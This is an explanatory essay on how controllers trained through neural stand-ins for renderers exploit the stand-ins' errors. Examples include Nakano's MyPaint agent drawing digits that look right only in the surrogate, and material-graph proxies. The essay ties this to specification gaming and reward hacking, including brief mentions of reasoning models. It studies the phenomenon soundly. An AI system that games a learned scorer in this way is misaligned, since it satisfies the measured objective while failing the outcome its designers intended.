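# How a learned controller exploits the errors of a neural stand-in for a renderer, and how the exploits are found

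## Why a renderer is replaced by a neural network, and how a controller is trained through it

A renderer is a program that turns commands into an image. Painting programs, 3D animation packages and the character editors of video games all contain one. When researchers want a machine to find the commands for a given picture, the renderer often gives no usable information about how to change the commands to bring the image closer to the target. One solution is to train a neural network to imitate the renderer, and then to train a second network, the controller, through the imitation. This method saves a great deal of computation, but it is prone to what machine learning researchers call model exploitation, in which the controller can settle on commands for which the imitation's image is closer to the target than the real renderer's image.

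### Drawing a digit

One example task is to make MyPaint, an open-source painting program, reproduce a handwritten 7 in a few brushstrokes. The 7 comes from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of digits. MyPaint is the renderer, R, and each stroke is an action, a. *Neural Painters* (Nakano, 2019) describes an action with twelve numbers: the pressure at the start and end of the stroke, the brush size, three colour values, and the coordinates of a start point, an end point and a control point that bends the stroke. The loss is a single number that measures how far the painted image is from the target image, x, for instance the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.

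A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the action. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. An optimiser can use the gradient to adjust all twelve numbers at once in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. The same method trains neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers.

MyPaint provides no such list. Part of the reason is rounding. If the program offers ten brush sizes, a small change in the requested size usually selects the same brush and leaves every pixel as it was, so the slope is zero. At the boundary between two sizes, the picture jumps and the slope is undefined. The same happens wherever an object's edge crosses a pixel. *GenDR*, a 2022 paper on renderers built to be differentiable, notes that conventional renderers formally have a derivative almost everywhere, though they are usually called non-differentiable.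 That derivative carries no information because it is nearly always zero. MyPaint is also random, so two runs of the same action give slightly different strokes, and this difference can hide the effect of a tiny change in the action.

*ZeroGrads* (Fischer and Ritschel, 2023) adds two obstacles common in graphics software. Many commercial packages are closed-source, so outsiders can't differentiate their code, and in other cases the gradient exists but takes too much computation. Estimating the gradient by nudging each input number up and down in turn takes two runs of the renderer per number. A painting of twenty strokes with twelve numbers each would need 480 runs for one step of the optimiser, and rounding would make many of the estimates zero.

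### The pipeline

Sending an error backwards through a learned model is an old idea in control theory. At the end of the 1980s, Jordan and Jacobs used it to balance a pole on a moving cart in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*. Grzeszczuk, Terzopoulos and Hinton brought it to graphics in 1998 with *Fast Neural Network Emulation of Dynamical Systems for Computer Animation*. Their networks imitated physics simulations of a pendulum, a truck, a lunar lander and a swimming dolphin. The networks ran roughly 10 to 100 times faster than the simulations and supplied approximate gradients for finding controls.

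Of the versions for drawing, *Unsupervised Image to Sequence Translation with Canvas-Drawer Networks* (Frans and Cheng, 2018) shows the parts most plainly. Its "canvas" network, written C, is the stand-in for the renderer, and its "drawer" network is the controller.

1. Sample actions at random from the range that the renderer accepts.
2. Run them in R and record the results. Each record holds the canvas before the stroke, the stroke, and the canvas after it. From time to time the procedure wipes the canvas and starts again from blank.
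3. Fit C to these records until C(a) is close to R(a) for actions of the kind sampled.
4. Freeze C, so that its weights no longer change.
5. Train the controller. It receives the target x and the current canvas and outputs a stroke; C draws the stroke; the controller receives the new canvas and outputs the next one. After the last stroke, the training program measures the distance between C's final canvas and x, and passes the gradient of that distance back through every application of C into the controller's weights.
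6. Run the trained controller's actions in R to get the real picture.

Step 5 uses the chain rule to compute the slope of the loss with respect to the controller's weights. This slope is the product of three factors: how the loss responds to the picture, how the picture responds to the action, and how the action responds to the weights. The second factor has to come from C, because R has no useful slopes, while C is a neural network and has a slope wherever one is needed. But step 3 fits C only by comparing its pictures with R's, so C's slopes are never checked against R.

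Step 1 also involves choosing which inputs to use as training examples. Grzeszczuk and colleagues wrote that the examples would ideally cover the range of inputs as uniformly as possible, but that it is more efficient to concentrate on the inputs that typically occur in use. This concentration is hard to achieve for a painting agent, because nobody knows which strokes it will produce until it has been trained.

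For the digits, Frans and Cheng used a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels and gave the drawer four curves, each with two endpoints and a control point. The drawer contained an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one stroke to the next. After each stroke, the new canvas was the pixel-by-pixel maximum of the old canvas and C's output, so ink could not disappear once drawn. They found that this helped both the gradients and the accuracy of the imitation. The drawer reached a pixelwise loss of about 2,306 with four curves and about 1,049 with twenty, though the longer sequences looked like sketching in tiny strokes. For line drawings of 512 by 512 pixels, they slid the drawer across the image in overlapping windows, with ten curves per window.

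### Why C must be frozen

The loss in step 5 depends on two sets of weights, the controller's and C's. If the optimiser could change both, it could easily lower the loss without learning to paint. The twelve numbers of a stroke could become an arbitrary code for the digit, and C its decoder. C would then output a perfect 7 for commands that make MyPaint draw a scribble. Frans and Cheng compare their system to an encoder and decoder, and note that most such pairs learn together. They held the decoder fixed because the code had to remain a list of strokes that people and ordinary programs could read.

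This practice also has a precedent in control. Hoffmann (2005) describes a scheme, published by Jordan and Rumelhart in 1992, in which the error passes through the forward model without changing the model's weights. Freezing in this sense means only that C is not trained on the controller's loss. A researcher can still keep fitting C to new data from the real system. Jordan and Jacobs did something close to this. They trained the model and controller at the same time, but corrected the model using only its error in predicting when the pole would fall.

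A frozen C cannot acquire new errors while the controller learns. It keeps all the errors it had when the fitting stopped.

### Stand-in loss, true loss and transfer gap

Once there are two ways to draw the same actions, there are two losses. Write d for the distance between two images. For the actions a that the controller has chosen,

- the stand-in loss is d(C(a), x), the distance from the target to the stand-in's picture;
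- the true loss is d(R(a), x), the distance from the target to the real renderer's picture;
- the transfer gap is the true loss minus the stand-in loss.

If R is random, as MyPaint is, the true loss is best averaged over several runs. A positive gap means the real picture is worse than it appeared in training. The optimiser in step 5 uses only the stand-in loss, so measuring the true loss and the gap requires running R.

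Researchers do not always say which loss they are reporting. Frans and Cheng list one pixelwise loss for each drawer without specifying whether R or C drew the picture, so readers cannot calculate the transfer gap for the digits.

### What the stand-in saves

It is possible to do without C. Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, trained an agent named SPIRAL on the real painting program, through MyPaint's software library. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. SPIRAL assigns a probability to every possible command and samples from these probabilities; the program paints the result; and after the last stroke the agent receives a reward. Training then raises the probability of commands that led to a better reward than expected and lowers the rest. In symbols, it minimises

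−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · [Rₜ − V(sₜ)],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of command aₜ in situation sₜ, Rₜ is the reward that followed (a number, unrelated to the renderer R) and V(sₜ) is the reward the agent expected. The formula contains no derivative of the renderer, so rounding does no harm. SPIRAL's commands were in fact all discrete, with stroke positions on a 32 by 32 grid, ten levels of pressure and twenty levels of each colour.

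An agent trained on R itself has no transfer gap. SPIRAL's reward did, however, have a learned part, which came from a discriminator network trained to tell the agent's pictures from the target images. Ganin and colleagues found this worked much better than rewarding the agent for low pixel distance. On digits, pixel distance alone did not produce reasonable reconstructions.

This approach took a lot of computation. Every trial ran the painting program, and the agent received only one reward, after twenty strokes. Ganin and colleagues trained a population of 12 agents at once, each with 64 CPU jobs and two GPU jobs. On photographs of faces, SPIRAL tended to cover its early strokes completely with later ones. Ganin and colleagues suspected that this happened because of the difficulty of credit assignment, which means working out which stroke earned the reward. A follow-up paper, *Unsupervised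 Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* (2019), states that such a sparse reward limits how many strokes an agent can learn to use.

Nakano repeated the face experiment with a stand-in for MyPaint, without reinforcement learning, on the one graphics processor that Google's Colaboratory notebook service provides. Nakano reports that SPIRAL had needed several large machines for a few days. Through C, each stroke gets its own gradient, and Nakano's agent did not cover its early strokes with later ones. The comparison is loose because Nakano also dropped the discrete variables from the action space. Nakano says that how well the actions transfer to the real program depends directly on how accurate the stand-in is.

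*Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Heng and Zhou, 2019) extended the method from digits and blurry faces to detailed photographs. The stand-in trained for 5 to 15 hours on random strokes drawn by a conventional graphics program, each defined by thirteen numbers for position, thickness, transparency and colour. The painting agent then trained for about 40 hours on a single graphics processor. It used 200 strokes for a face and 400 for a photograph from ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. Training combined both approaches. A second network, the critic, estimated the value of future strokes, as in reinforcement learning, while the gradient for the current stroke came through the stand-in.

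Huang and colleagues' clearest evidence that the stand-in helps comes from removing it while keeping the underlying learning algorithm. Pixel distance to the target was then twenty times larger, and still five times larger after they improved the version without the stand-in. They also report a distance one third of SPIRAL's at twenty strokes, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute that gap to the stand-in. They count the neural renderer in the computation needed to paint a finished image, which suggests that the network drew the paintings they measured. If so, the distances were measured on the stand-in's output, and they show much better optimisation but not how the same strokes would look in the original graphics program.

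More recent work on strokes, such as *Birth of a Painting* (2025), tends to write the renderer itself in differentiable form instead of training a network to imitate it. In *Differentiable Stroke Planning with Dual Parameterization for Efficient and High-Fidelity Painting Creation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the opacity of a stroke fade smoothly with distance from its centre line, so that a small movement always changes some pixels. They use the agent of Huang and colleagues as a baseline. Learned stand-ins are still used where rewriting the renderer is impractical. In *Neural Render Proxies for Interactive and Differentiable Lighting*, Sancho, Rath and colleagues (2026) built one for film lighting, where the production renderer takes minutes to hours per frame. Their network redraws a scene 30 to 60 times a second and provides gradients for the position and brightness of the lights.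 They list approximation bias among its drawbacks.

### Names for the fault

The broadest term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They count the training environment as part of the specification, and under that definition a stand-in for a renderer is part of it too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour as satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as desired.

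Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward or loss as written but poorly on the objective its designer intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers use the term only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring rule.

Model exploitation is behaviour that scores well under a learned model of the environment because the model is wrong, and does worse in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalises this with rankings. Two models form an exploitable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In painting, the stand-in and the real renderer form such a pair if some set of strokes a has a lower stand-in loss than another set b but a higher true loss.

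The formal definition concerns the models, so it can be met even if no controller has found the strokes in question. It also differs from a positive transfer gap. If C made every picture look closer to the target by the same amount, the gap would be positive everywhere, but the best strokes under C would still be best under R. The harm comes from errors that vary between actions, because those can change which action the optimiser picks.

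## How optimisation turns small errors into a lower loss

Some of the stand-in's errors lower the stand-in loss and others raise it, and a few lines of algebra separate the two.

### The error inside the loss

Write the stand-in's picture as C(a) = R(a) + e(a). Here e(a) is the stand-in's error, a list with one number per pixel, positive where C draws the pixel too bright and negative where it draws the pixel too dark. Write r = R(a) − x for the residual, the difference that remains between the real picture and the target. With the sum of squared pixel differences as the loss, the true loss is |r|² and the stand-in loss is

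|C(a) − x|² = |r + e|² = |r|² + 2r·e + |e|²,

where r·e means the residual times the error, summed over all pixels.

The last term is never negative, so on its own it can only raise the stand-in loss. The middle term is negative when errors and residuals tend to have opposite signs, for example when R leaves a patch too bright and C draws the same patch darker. If this negative term outweighs the last one, the stand-in loss drops below the true loss and the transfer gap, −2r·e − |e|², is positive. Geometrically, the error then points from the real picture towards the target. For a single pixel, any error between 0 and −2r lowers the stand-in loss, and an error of exactly −r cancels the residual completely.

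If the real renderer R leaves every pixel of a 100-pixel picture 0.10 too bright, the true loss is 100 × 0.10² = 1.00. If C draws every pixel 0.05 darker than R does, the middle term is 2 × 100 × 0.10 × (−0.05) = −1.00 and the last term is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. The stand-in loss is therefore 0.25, three quarters lower than the true loss, even though the real picture has not changed. An error of the same size in the other direction gives a stand-in loss of 2.25. If the sign of the error varies at random from pixel to pixel, the middle term averages zero and the stand-in loss is about 1.25, give or take 0.1.

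The squared error |e|² is 0.25 in all three cases, so they would count as equally good when C is trained on squared pixel error. The squared error also makes the stand-in loss slightly too high at an ordinary action, where the errors are unrelated to the residual. The stand-in loss falls below the true loss only at actions where the errors oppose the residual.

Small errors matter because the middle term shrinks in proportion to e, while the last term shrinks in proportion to e². If the error in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.005 per pixel, a twentieth of the residual, the middle term is still −0.10 but the last is only 0.0025, so the loss looks about 10% lower than it is.

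### Choosing among many actions

A search over enough actions will find some where C's errors happen to oppose the residual, even though nothing in the fitting of C makes them do so. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true loss of exactly 1.0, and C adds an independent, normally distributed error to each loss, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. Most of the actions then appear to have a loss between 0.95 and 1.05. The lowest of 1,000 normal draws is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the best action appears to have a loss of 1.0 − 3.24 × 0.05, or about 0.84, although its true loss is still 1.0.

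Each estimate in this example is unbiased, but taking the minimum introduces a bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the decision maker should expect disappointment on average even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value: the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The effect grows slowly with the number of options. With a million actions instead of 1,000, the lowest estimate in this example would be 0.76 instead of 0.84.

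Ben-Haim also gives a short proof, which carries over to losses. Write S(a) for the stand-in loss and T(a) for the true loss. Let â be the action with the lowest stand-in loss and a° the action with the lowest true loss. Then S(â) ≤ S(a°) and T(â) ≥ T(a°), and subtracting the second from the first gives

S(â) − T(â) ≤ S(a°) − T(a°).

Because a° does not depend on the errors, the right-hand side averages zero if the errors are unbiased. The left-hand side, the error at the chosen action, must therefore average zero or less. The proof does not need the errors to be normally distributed or independent. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the effect to overfitting, where a model chosen for its low error on one set of examples does worse on new ones.

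The worst case is when the true losses are equal, because the errors alone then determine the choice. In a 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations (the original article gave 0.22). It falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two and 0.07 at three. The curse therefore mostly disappears only when the true differences are two or three times the size of the errors. For a painting controller, the differences are probably large enough early in training, when most strokes are plainly wrong, but too small late in training, when the remaining candidates differ by less than C's errors.

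When true values and errors both vary, some of the winner's apparent advantage is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which is about language models that improve by testing candidate changes, gives the false share of the advantage as the share of the variance that comes from noise. Suppose the true losses of the 1,000 actions also spread around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The apparent losses then have a standard deviation of 0.071, and the lowest is about 0.77. Half the variance is noise, so half the advantage is false. The chosen action's expected true loss is about 0.885, which is better than the average of 1.0 but worse than the apparent 0.77.

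The example is too pessimistic for a neural network because it assumes independent errors. Two slightly different strokes produce nearly the same picture from C, with nearly the same error. Smith and Winkler consider a case with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always agree, in which case the average disappointment is zero. A thousand neighbouring strokes therefore offer a much narrower range of errors to choose from than a thousand independent draws.

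In the 100-pixel picture, picking the best of many random error patterns also lowers the loss only so far. With random signs, the stand-in loss averages 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the best of 1,000 independent patterns would have a loss of about 0.93, with roughly 66 of the errors in the favourable direction. Getting all 100 in that direction, which lowers the loss to 0.25, takes a more directed search.

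### Following the slopes

C makes a directed search possible because it supplies slopes. Let E(a) = S(a) − T(a) be the error in the stand-in loss S, which is the transfer gap with its sign reversed. The slope of S is then the slope of T plus the slope of E, and the optimiser receives only the sum.

Suppose E has a slope of 0.01 in each of 100 parameters, about as many as eight MyPaint strokes have. Moving every parameter by 0.1 in the direction that lowers E reduces it by 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the direction of each move is random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change is 0.01 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.01. With n parameters, the directed change is √n times the typical random one. The best of 1,000 random moves would reduce E by about 0.03. A random move achieves the full 0.1 only if all 100 signs are right, which has a chance of about one in 10³⁰. When the slope of T is small,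 one gradient calculation gives all 100 signs.

The same sum explains adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many inputs and roughly linear behaviour are enough to make a model vulnerable. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount in the direction of its weight, the total effect grows with the number of pixels, while the change in each pixel stays the same size. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. After they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the classifier's loss, it misclassified 99%. Random noise has little effect by comparison, because its expected contribution along any fixed direction is zero.

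Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explicitly connected adversarial examples to design. They studied the search for proteins, robot shapes and materials using a network trained on past experiments. Starting from a known design, they took repeated gradient steps to raise the network's prediction, much as one makes an adversarial example, and treated the results as the inputs most likely to have falsely high predicted values. A controller differs from an adversarial attack on images in two ways. It can move its actions anywhere in the permitted range, whereas the change to an image is kept small so that people will not notice it. Its gradient also includes the slope of the true loss, which often opposes the slope of the error.

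Suppose the controller has already reached the action with the lowest true loss. Further training then makes the real picture worse while lowering the stand-in loss. T is flat at that action, and moving any one parameter by u raises it by 0.05u². The error E still has a slope of 0.01 in each parameter, so moving a parameter by u in the favourable direction changes the stand-in loss by 0.05u² − 0.01u, which is lowest at u = 0.1. Over 100 parameters, this move raises the true loss by 0.05 and lowers E by 0.1, so the stand-in loss falls by 0.05.

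The controller needs no intent to exploit the stand-in's errors. The update subtracts a multiple of a slope, whether that slope comes from the renderer's behaviour or from the stand-in's mistakes. Even picking the lowest of 1,000 noisy estimates is enough to produce a gap between the estimated and true values. Researchers use the language of belief as shorthand, as when Nakano describes an agent "thinking it can use a thicker brush than it actually can", but the explanation does not depend on it.

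A stand-in's slope can also be wrong without any exploitation, even at a point where its output matches the simulator's. In *Learning While Searching*, Obeed and Jian (2026) trained a network to propose engineering designs through a stand-in for a simulator, holding the stand-in fixed during each update of the network. They tested this on simulators whose true slopes they could compute. When they corrected the stand-in only at the design just proposed, its slope pointed downhill on the true error in 47% of checks, no better than chance. Periodic retraining on all the accumulated data raised this to 92% on one benchmark and 79% on another. Without that retraining, the search stalled.

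### What a bound on the error guarantees

If the stand-in loss is close to the true loss everywhere, optimisation cannot do much harm. Suppose the two differ by at most δ for every action, and let â and a° be the best actions under S and T, as before. Then

T(â) ≤ S(â) + δ ≤ S(a°) + δ ≤ T(a°) + 2δ.

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step holds because â has the lowest stand-in loss. So the chosen action is at most 2δ worse than the best one available. The difference can be exactly 2δ. With δ = 0.05, an action with a true loss of 0.90 and another with a true loss of 1.00 can both appear to have a loss of 0.95, and the optimiser may pick either. If the optimiser stops short of the minimum stand-in loss, the remaining gap is added to the 2δ. *Simulation-Optimization of Systems of Optimizers* (2026) states the same 2δ bound and tightens it to δ for a stand-in that never overestimates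 the loss.

This guarantee is hard to obtain because its condition must hold everywhere, even for actions that no optimiser would choose. In the 100-pixel example, an error of 0.05 per pixel could move the loss from 1.00 to 2.25, so δ would have to be at least 1.25, and a guarantee of 2.5 is no use for a picture whose true loss is 1.00. Bounja, Achchab and Sakat (2026), in *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers*, look for weaker conditions that involve only the region the stand-in selects, and they show that accuracy there isn't enough by itself. A simple case of their construction has one parameter u between 0 and 1, a true loss of u² and a stand-in loss of 1 + (u − 1)². The stand-in loss is lowest at u = 1, where both losses equal 1 and the transfer gap is zero. The true loss is lowest at u = 0, where it is 0, but the stand-in loss there is 2, so the optimiser avoids the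 best action, and a measurement at the action it chooses would not detect the error.

A low average error guarantees much less, because the optimiser can choose an action where the error is far above average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which higher values are better. A decision t lies between 0 and 1. Its true benefit rises in a straight line from zero at t = 0 to a peak just before t = 1, then drops steeply back to zero at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over t, fits a straight line through the origin. This line follows the true benefit closely almost everywhere. If the peak is 1 and lies at t = 0.99, the mean squared error is about 0.003. But the line keeps rising up to t = 1, so the optimiser picks t = 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is zero.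 Moving the peak closer to t = 1 shrinks the mean squared error towards zero but leaves the overestimate almost as large as the peak.

Such sudden drops may be rare in real quantities, but Bastani and colleagues argue that the example needed one only because it has a single dimension, and that many dimensions leave more room for such errors. They also ran a simulation modelled on the assignment of refugees to cities, with data built so that no assignment could beat a random one on expected employment. The standard method is to fit a predictive model, optimise the assignment against it and evaluate the result with model predictions. In the simulation, this produced estimated gains of around 60%.

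If a brushstroke has twelve parameters, the strokes for which every parameter lies in the top tenth of its range make up 0.1¹², or one trillionth, of all possible strokes. A million random training strokes would almost certainly miss that corner, and however badly C draws there, its average error on random strokes would hardly change. A controller can still reach the corner by following the slope of the loss. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes this as the key difficulty of optimising from a fixed dataset: the best designs may lie where the data are thin, and the search can drift into regions where the model is unreliable.

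*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that the optimiser's success depends more on whether the stand-in ranks the best candidates correctly than on whether it predicts accurately across the whole range.

### When the effect should be weak

This reasoning predicts weak exploitation in some conditions, such as when there are few parameters. With the slopes in the earlier example, the same move would reduce E by only 0.004 with four parameters, compared with 0.1 with 100. Four parameters are also easier to cover with training data, because ten values of each make 10,000 combinations, compared with a trillion for a twelve-parameter stroke.

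Dense training data also helps because it leaves fewer places where C's error can be large or change quickly, provided the network is flexible enough to fit the data. Bastani and colleagues' straight line failed even with unlimited data because no straight line could follow the drop. Dense data can also take too much computation, since each example requires a full run of the renderer. Fischer and Ritschel judged that a stand-in fitted to the whole range from a few samples would be very approximate, so they fit theirs only around the current solution and keep updating it as the solution moves.

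Optimising only briefly should also limit the effect. A search that examines few actions has few errors to select from, and a short run of gradient steps usually stays near its starting point. C is probably accurate there if the starting point lies among the training examples. Early steps also tend to follow the slope of the true loss, which is steep while the picture is still poor.

A large number of parameters does not make exploitation certain, however. In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) optimised designs by gradient descent through neural networks that imitate physics simulators, then scored the designs in the original simulators. Their largest task was to steer a stream of water towards given targets with a landscape of 625 adjustable heights, and the resulting landscapes worked in the original simulator. In smaller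 tasks with two-dimensional water and tools, the designs scored 3.9% to 37.5% better than those from a sampling method that used the original simulator throughout, even though the network had trained only on scenes with a few straight ramps. For an aircraft wing section, optimising through a single network gave a drag coefficient of 0.01919, compared with 0.01902 from a specialised solver.

These results show only that the designs were good; the stand-in and true scores may still have disagreed. In the water tasks, the designs began to get worse when the simulation ran for more than about 225 steps. Allen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the success. They had added noise to the training data, which may have made the network's slopes smoother, and the network had learned local rules for how particles collide, which still apply when the overall shape is new. In terms of the 100-parameter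 example, both would keep the slope of E small compared with the slope of T, so the optimiser would mostly follow the real physics.

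## What painting agents and material optimisers did with the errors

The clearest reports of a controller exploiting a stand-in for a renderer come from Nakano's experiments with MyPaint. *Neural Painters* shows a digit that looks right in the stand-in's picture but wrong in MyPaint. Similar faults appeared in later work on digital materials, though other researchers reported that their controllers transferred well to the real renderer. The researchers rarely published both the stand-in loss and the true loss for the same actions, so most of the evidence is pictures.

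### Two imitations of a brushstroke

Nakano's stand-in draws a single stroke from the twelve numbers of an action, and a fixed formula then layers the strokes on the canvas. Nakano (2019) described an earlier version in a January blog post. That version began with a stand-in that had to predict the whole canvas after up to ten random strokes. This stand-in lost more detail as the strokes piled up, and single strokes were much easier to imitate.

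For the paper, Nakano built two kinds of stand-in. One used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Nakano trained the autoencoder on MyPaint strokes, then trained a separate network to turn an action into the code for its stroke. MyPaint's larger brushes leave a dotted texture, which the autoencoder smoothed into a smudge. A likely reason is that the code is too short to record where every dot fell. If a pixel is black in half the strokes that share a code and white in the other half, a decoder trained on squared error minimises that error by drawing the pixel mid-grey.

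The other stand-in was a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator draws a stroke directly from the action, and a discriminator learns to tell real action-stroke pairs from generated ones. A smooth grey smudge is easy to recognise as fake, so the generator has to produce some texture. Nakano found its strokes rougher and more realistic than the autoencoder's, though still imperfect. Realistic dots can also be in the wrong places. The generator has no random input, so it draws the same dots whenever it gets the same action, whereas MyPaint varies them. A controller could in principle rely on a dot that MyPaint will not repeat.

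Nakano then trained an agent through the stand-in to copy handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and photographs of faces. For each example, the paper prints the target, the stand-in's painting and MyPaint's painting of the same strokes. A transfer gap could be calculated from these three images, but Nakano gives no distances between them. The images show that the two paintings sometimes differ visibly, but not how often or by how much on average.

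### Brush widths that do not exist

The paper also explains why Nakano dropped SPIRAL's discrete settings, which gave brush size and pressure ten levels each and used a yes-or-no flag to lift the brush off the canvas. A neural network accepts any number, including sizes between two levels. Its training examples exist only at the levels, so they do not determine what it draws in between. Nakano points out that this holds even for a stand-in that copies the program perfectly at every valid setting.

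In an invented example, level 5 draws a line 5 pixels wide and level 6 draws one 6 pixels wide. The target is a black line 5.5 pixels wide and 20 pixels long. A pixel that the line partly covers has a darkness between 0 and 1. The stand-in C is exact at both levels and draws intermediate widths at values between them.

1. The controller starts at level 5 with the line correctly centred. The line is a quarter of a pixel short on each side, so 40 edge pixels are wrong by 0.25, and the loss is 40 × 0.25² = 2.5. C and MyPaint agree.
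2. C's slope indicates that a wider line would lower the loss. The controller raises the size to 5.1, then 5.2, and stops at 5.5, where C's picture matches the target and the stand-in loss is zero.
3. MyPaint rounds 5.5 to 5 or 6. Either way, each side of the real line is a quarter of a pixel out, and the true loss is still 2.5.

The transfer gap is 2.5, although C has no error at any size that MyPaint accepts. The gap does no harm here, because no single real stroke could have achieved a true loss below 2.5.

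The harm starts when strokes depend on one another. If the target is a band 11 pixels wide, a stroke of width 5 beside a stroke of width 6 fills it exactly. In C, two strokes of width 5.5 fill it just as well, so the loss doesn't favour the pair that MyPaint can draw. If the optimiser chooses 5.5 and MyPaint rounds both strokes down, the real band has a half-pixel gap along the middle and is a quarter of a pixel short at each edge. Its true loss is 20 × 0.5² + 2.5 = 7.5, whereas widths of 5 and 6 would have given a loss of zero.

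In Nakano's printed example, the stand-in draws a digit with a thicker line than MyPaint does. Nakano attributes the difference to this rounding.

### Between brush down and brush lifted

The flag for lifting the brush caused worse trouble. The brush draws when the flag is 0 and leaves no mark when it is 1. MyPaint has no values in between, so there are no real strokes against which to check a network's output for those values, and the two networks produced different results. When Nakano moved the flag gradually from 0 to 1 in the paper's stand-in, the stroke flickered and eventually disappeared. In the blog post's stand-in, the stroke began to curve and grow fainter, and vanished at about 0.35.

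The agent in the blog post soon produced only invisible strokes. Once the flag passed 0.35, C drew a blank image, and slight changes to the flag or to the stroke's position, size or curvature left the image blank. Every slope was therefore zero, and training stopped. Nakano restarted it by fixing the flag at 0.

The stand-in causes this failure because, when the flag is at 1, its gradients don't guide the controller back to a visible stroke. This is not model exploitation. C and MyPaint both draw nothing at that setting, so there is no transfer gap, and a blank canvas is a poor copy of a digit in both.

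### Thick digits from short, curved strokes

The blog post also describes the most convincing exploit. That version of MyPaint offered only two brush sizes, 0.2 and 0.7, and some of the target digits were thicker than the larger brush could draw. The agent learned to use short, highly curved strokes, which the stand-in drew as lines thicker than 0.7. In MyPaint, the same strokes looked nothing like the stand-in's picture. Nakano described this as the agent exploiting a glitch in the stand-in.

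This error came from the shape of the stroke, not from rounding. A width between 0.2 and 0.7 interpolates between two real brushes, but these lines were thicker than either. MyPaint accepts short, curved strokes like any others, so making every setting continuous would not have removed the error.

Before training the agent, Nakano had noticed that the autoencoder had some trouble with highly curved strokes that ended right next to their starting point. The post does not connect this with the thick digits, but the strokes in those digits are much like the ones that caused trouble. Such strokes are also rare in random training data. If the start and end points are independent and uniformly random on a square canvas, only about 3% of strokes end within a tenth of the canvas's width of where they began.

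When announcing the project, Nakano wrote that the strokes "transfer seamlessly to a real paint program". That may fairly describe most of them, but the errors reported in the post can't confirm it. They appear to have been measured on the stand-in's output, because Nakano kept MyPaint out of the agent's training to save time. The agent reached a mean squared error of about 0.01 on digits. On faces, the error fell from about 0.019 with 15 strokes to 0.015 with 30 and 0.0125 with 50.

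More strokes could also have widened the gap. Nakano discarded MyPaint's transparency data before training the stand-in, and for colour paintings estimated each stroke's opacity from how dark its pixels were. Any error in that estimate affects every layer of paint, so it can build up more in a painting of 50 strokes.

### Patterns that the real generator cannot make

A stand-in can also produce outputs that the real program cannot, as happened in work on material graphs. Artists use these graphs to describe surfaces such as brick or leather for films and games. A graph connects small programs called generators, which draw patterns such as bricks, tiles or scratches, with others called filters, which adjust and combine the patterns. An earlier system, MATch, could optimise the filters by gradient descent, but not most generators, which have discrete settings such as the number of bricks in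 a row. In *Node Graph Optimization Using Differentiable Proxies*, Hu, Guerrero and colleagues (2022) trained neural stand-ins for the generators so that they could fit a whole graph to a photograph.

Hu and colleagues first tried StyleGAN2, a widely used image-generating network, and trained it on patterns from a real generator. An ordinary StyleGAN2 turns random numbers into an internal latent code and then into an image, without taking the real generator's settings as input, so they searched over the latent codes. The search led to patterns that the real generator could not make and that also matched the target poorly.

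An autoencoder gave a more deceptive result. In the paper's *Supplemental Materials* (2022), the finished material looks close to the target, but the underlying pattern is again one the real generator cannot produce. The autoencoder's code had 4 × 4 × 256 = 4,096 numbers, far more than a brick or tile generator has settings. The decoder was trained only on codes from real patterns, but the optimiser could move to any other code.

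Codes like these have no true loss, because the real generator cannot run them. Translating each code into settings would have required another network, which would have added its own errors. Hu and colleagues instead rebuilt StyleGAN2 to take the generator's settings as its only input. They removed its random noise, so that each group of settings gave one image, and trained it to match the real pattern for those settings. The optimiser then adjusts the settings, which can go straight into the real generator. The stand-in's picture may still be wrong, but it can now be checked against the real one.

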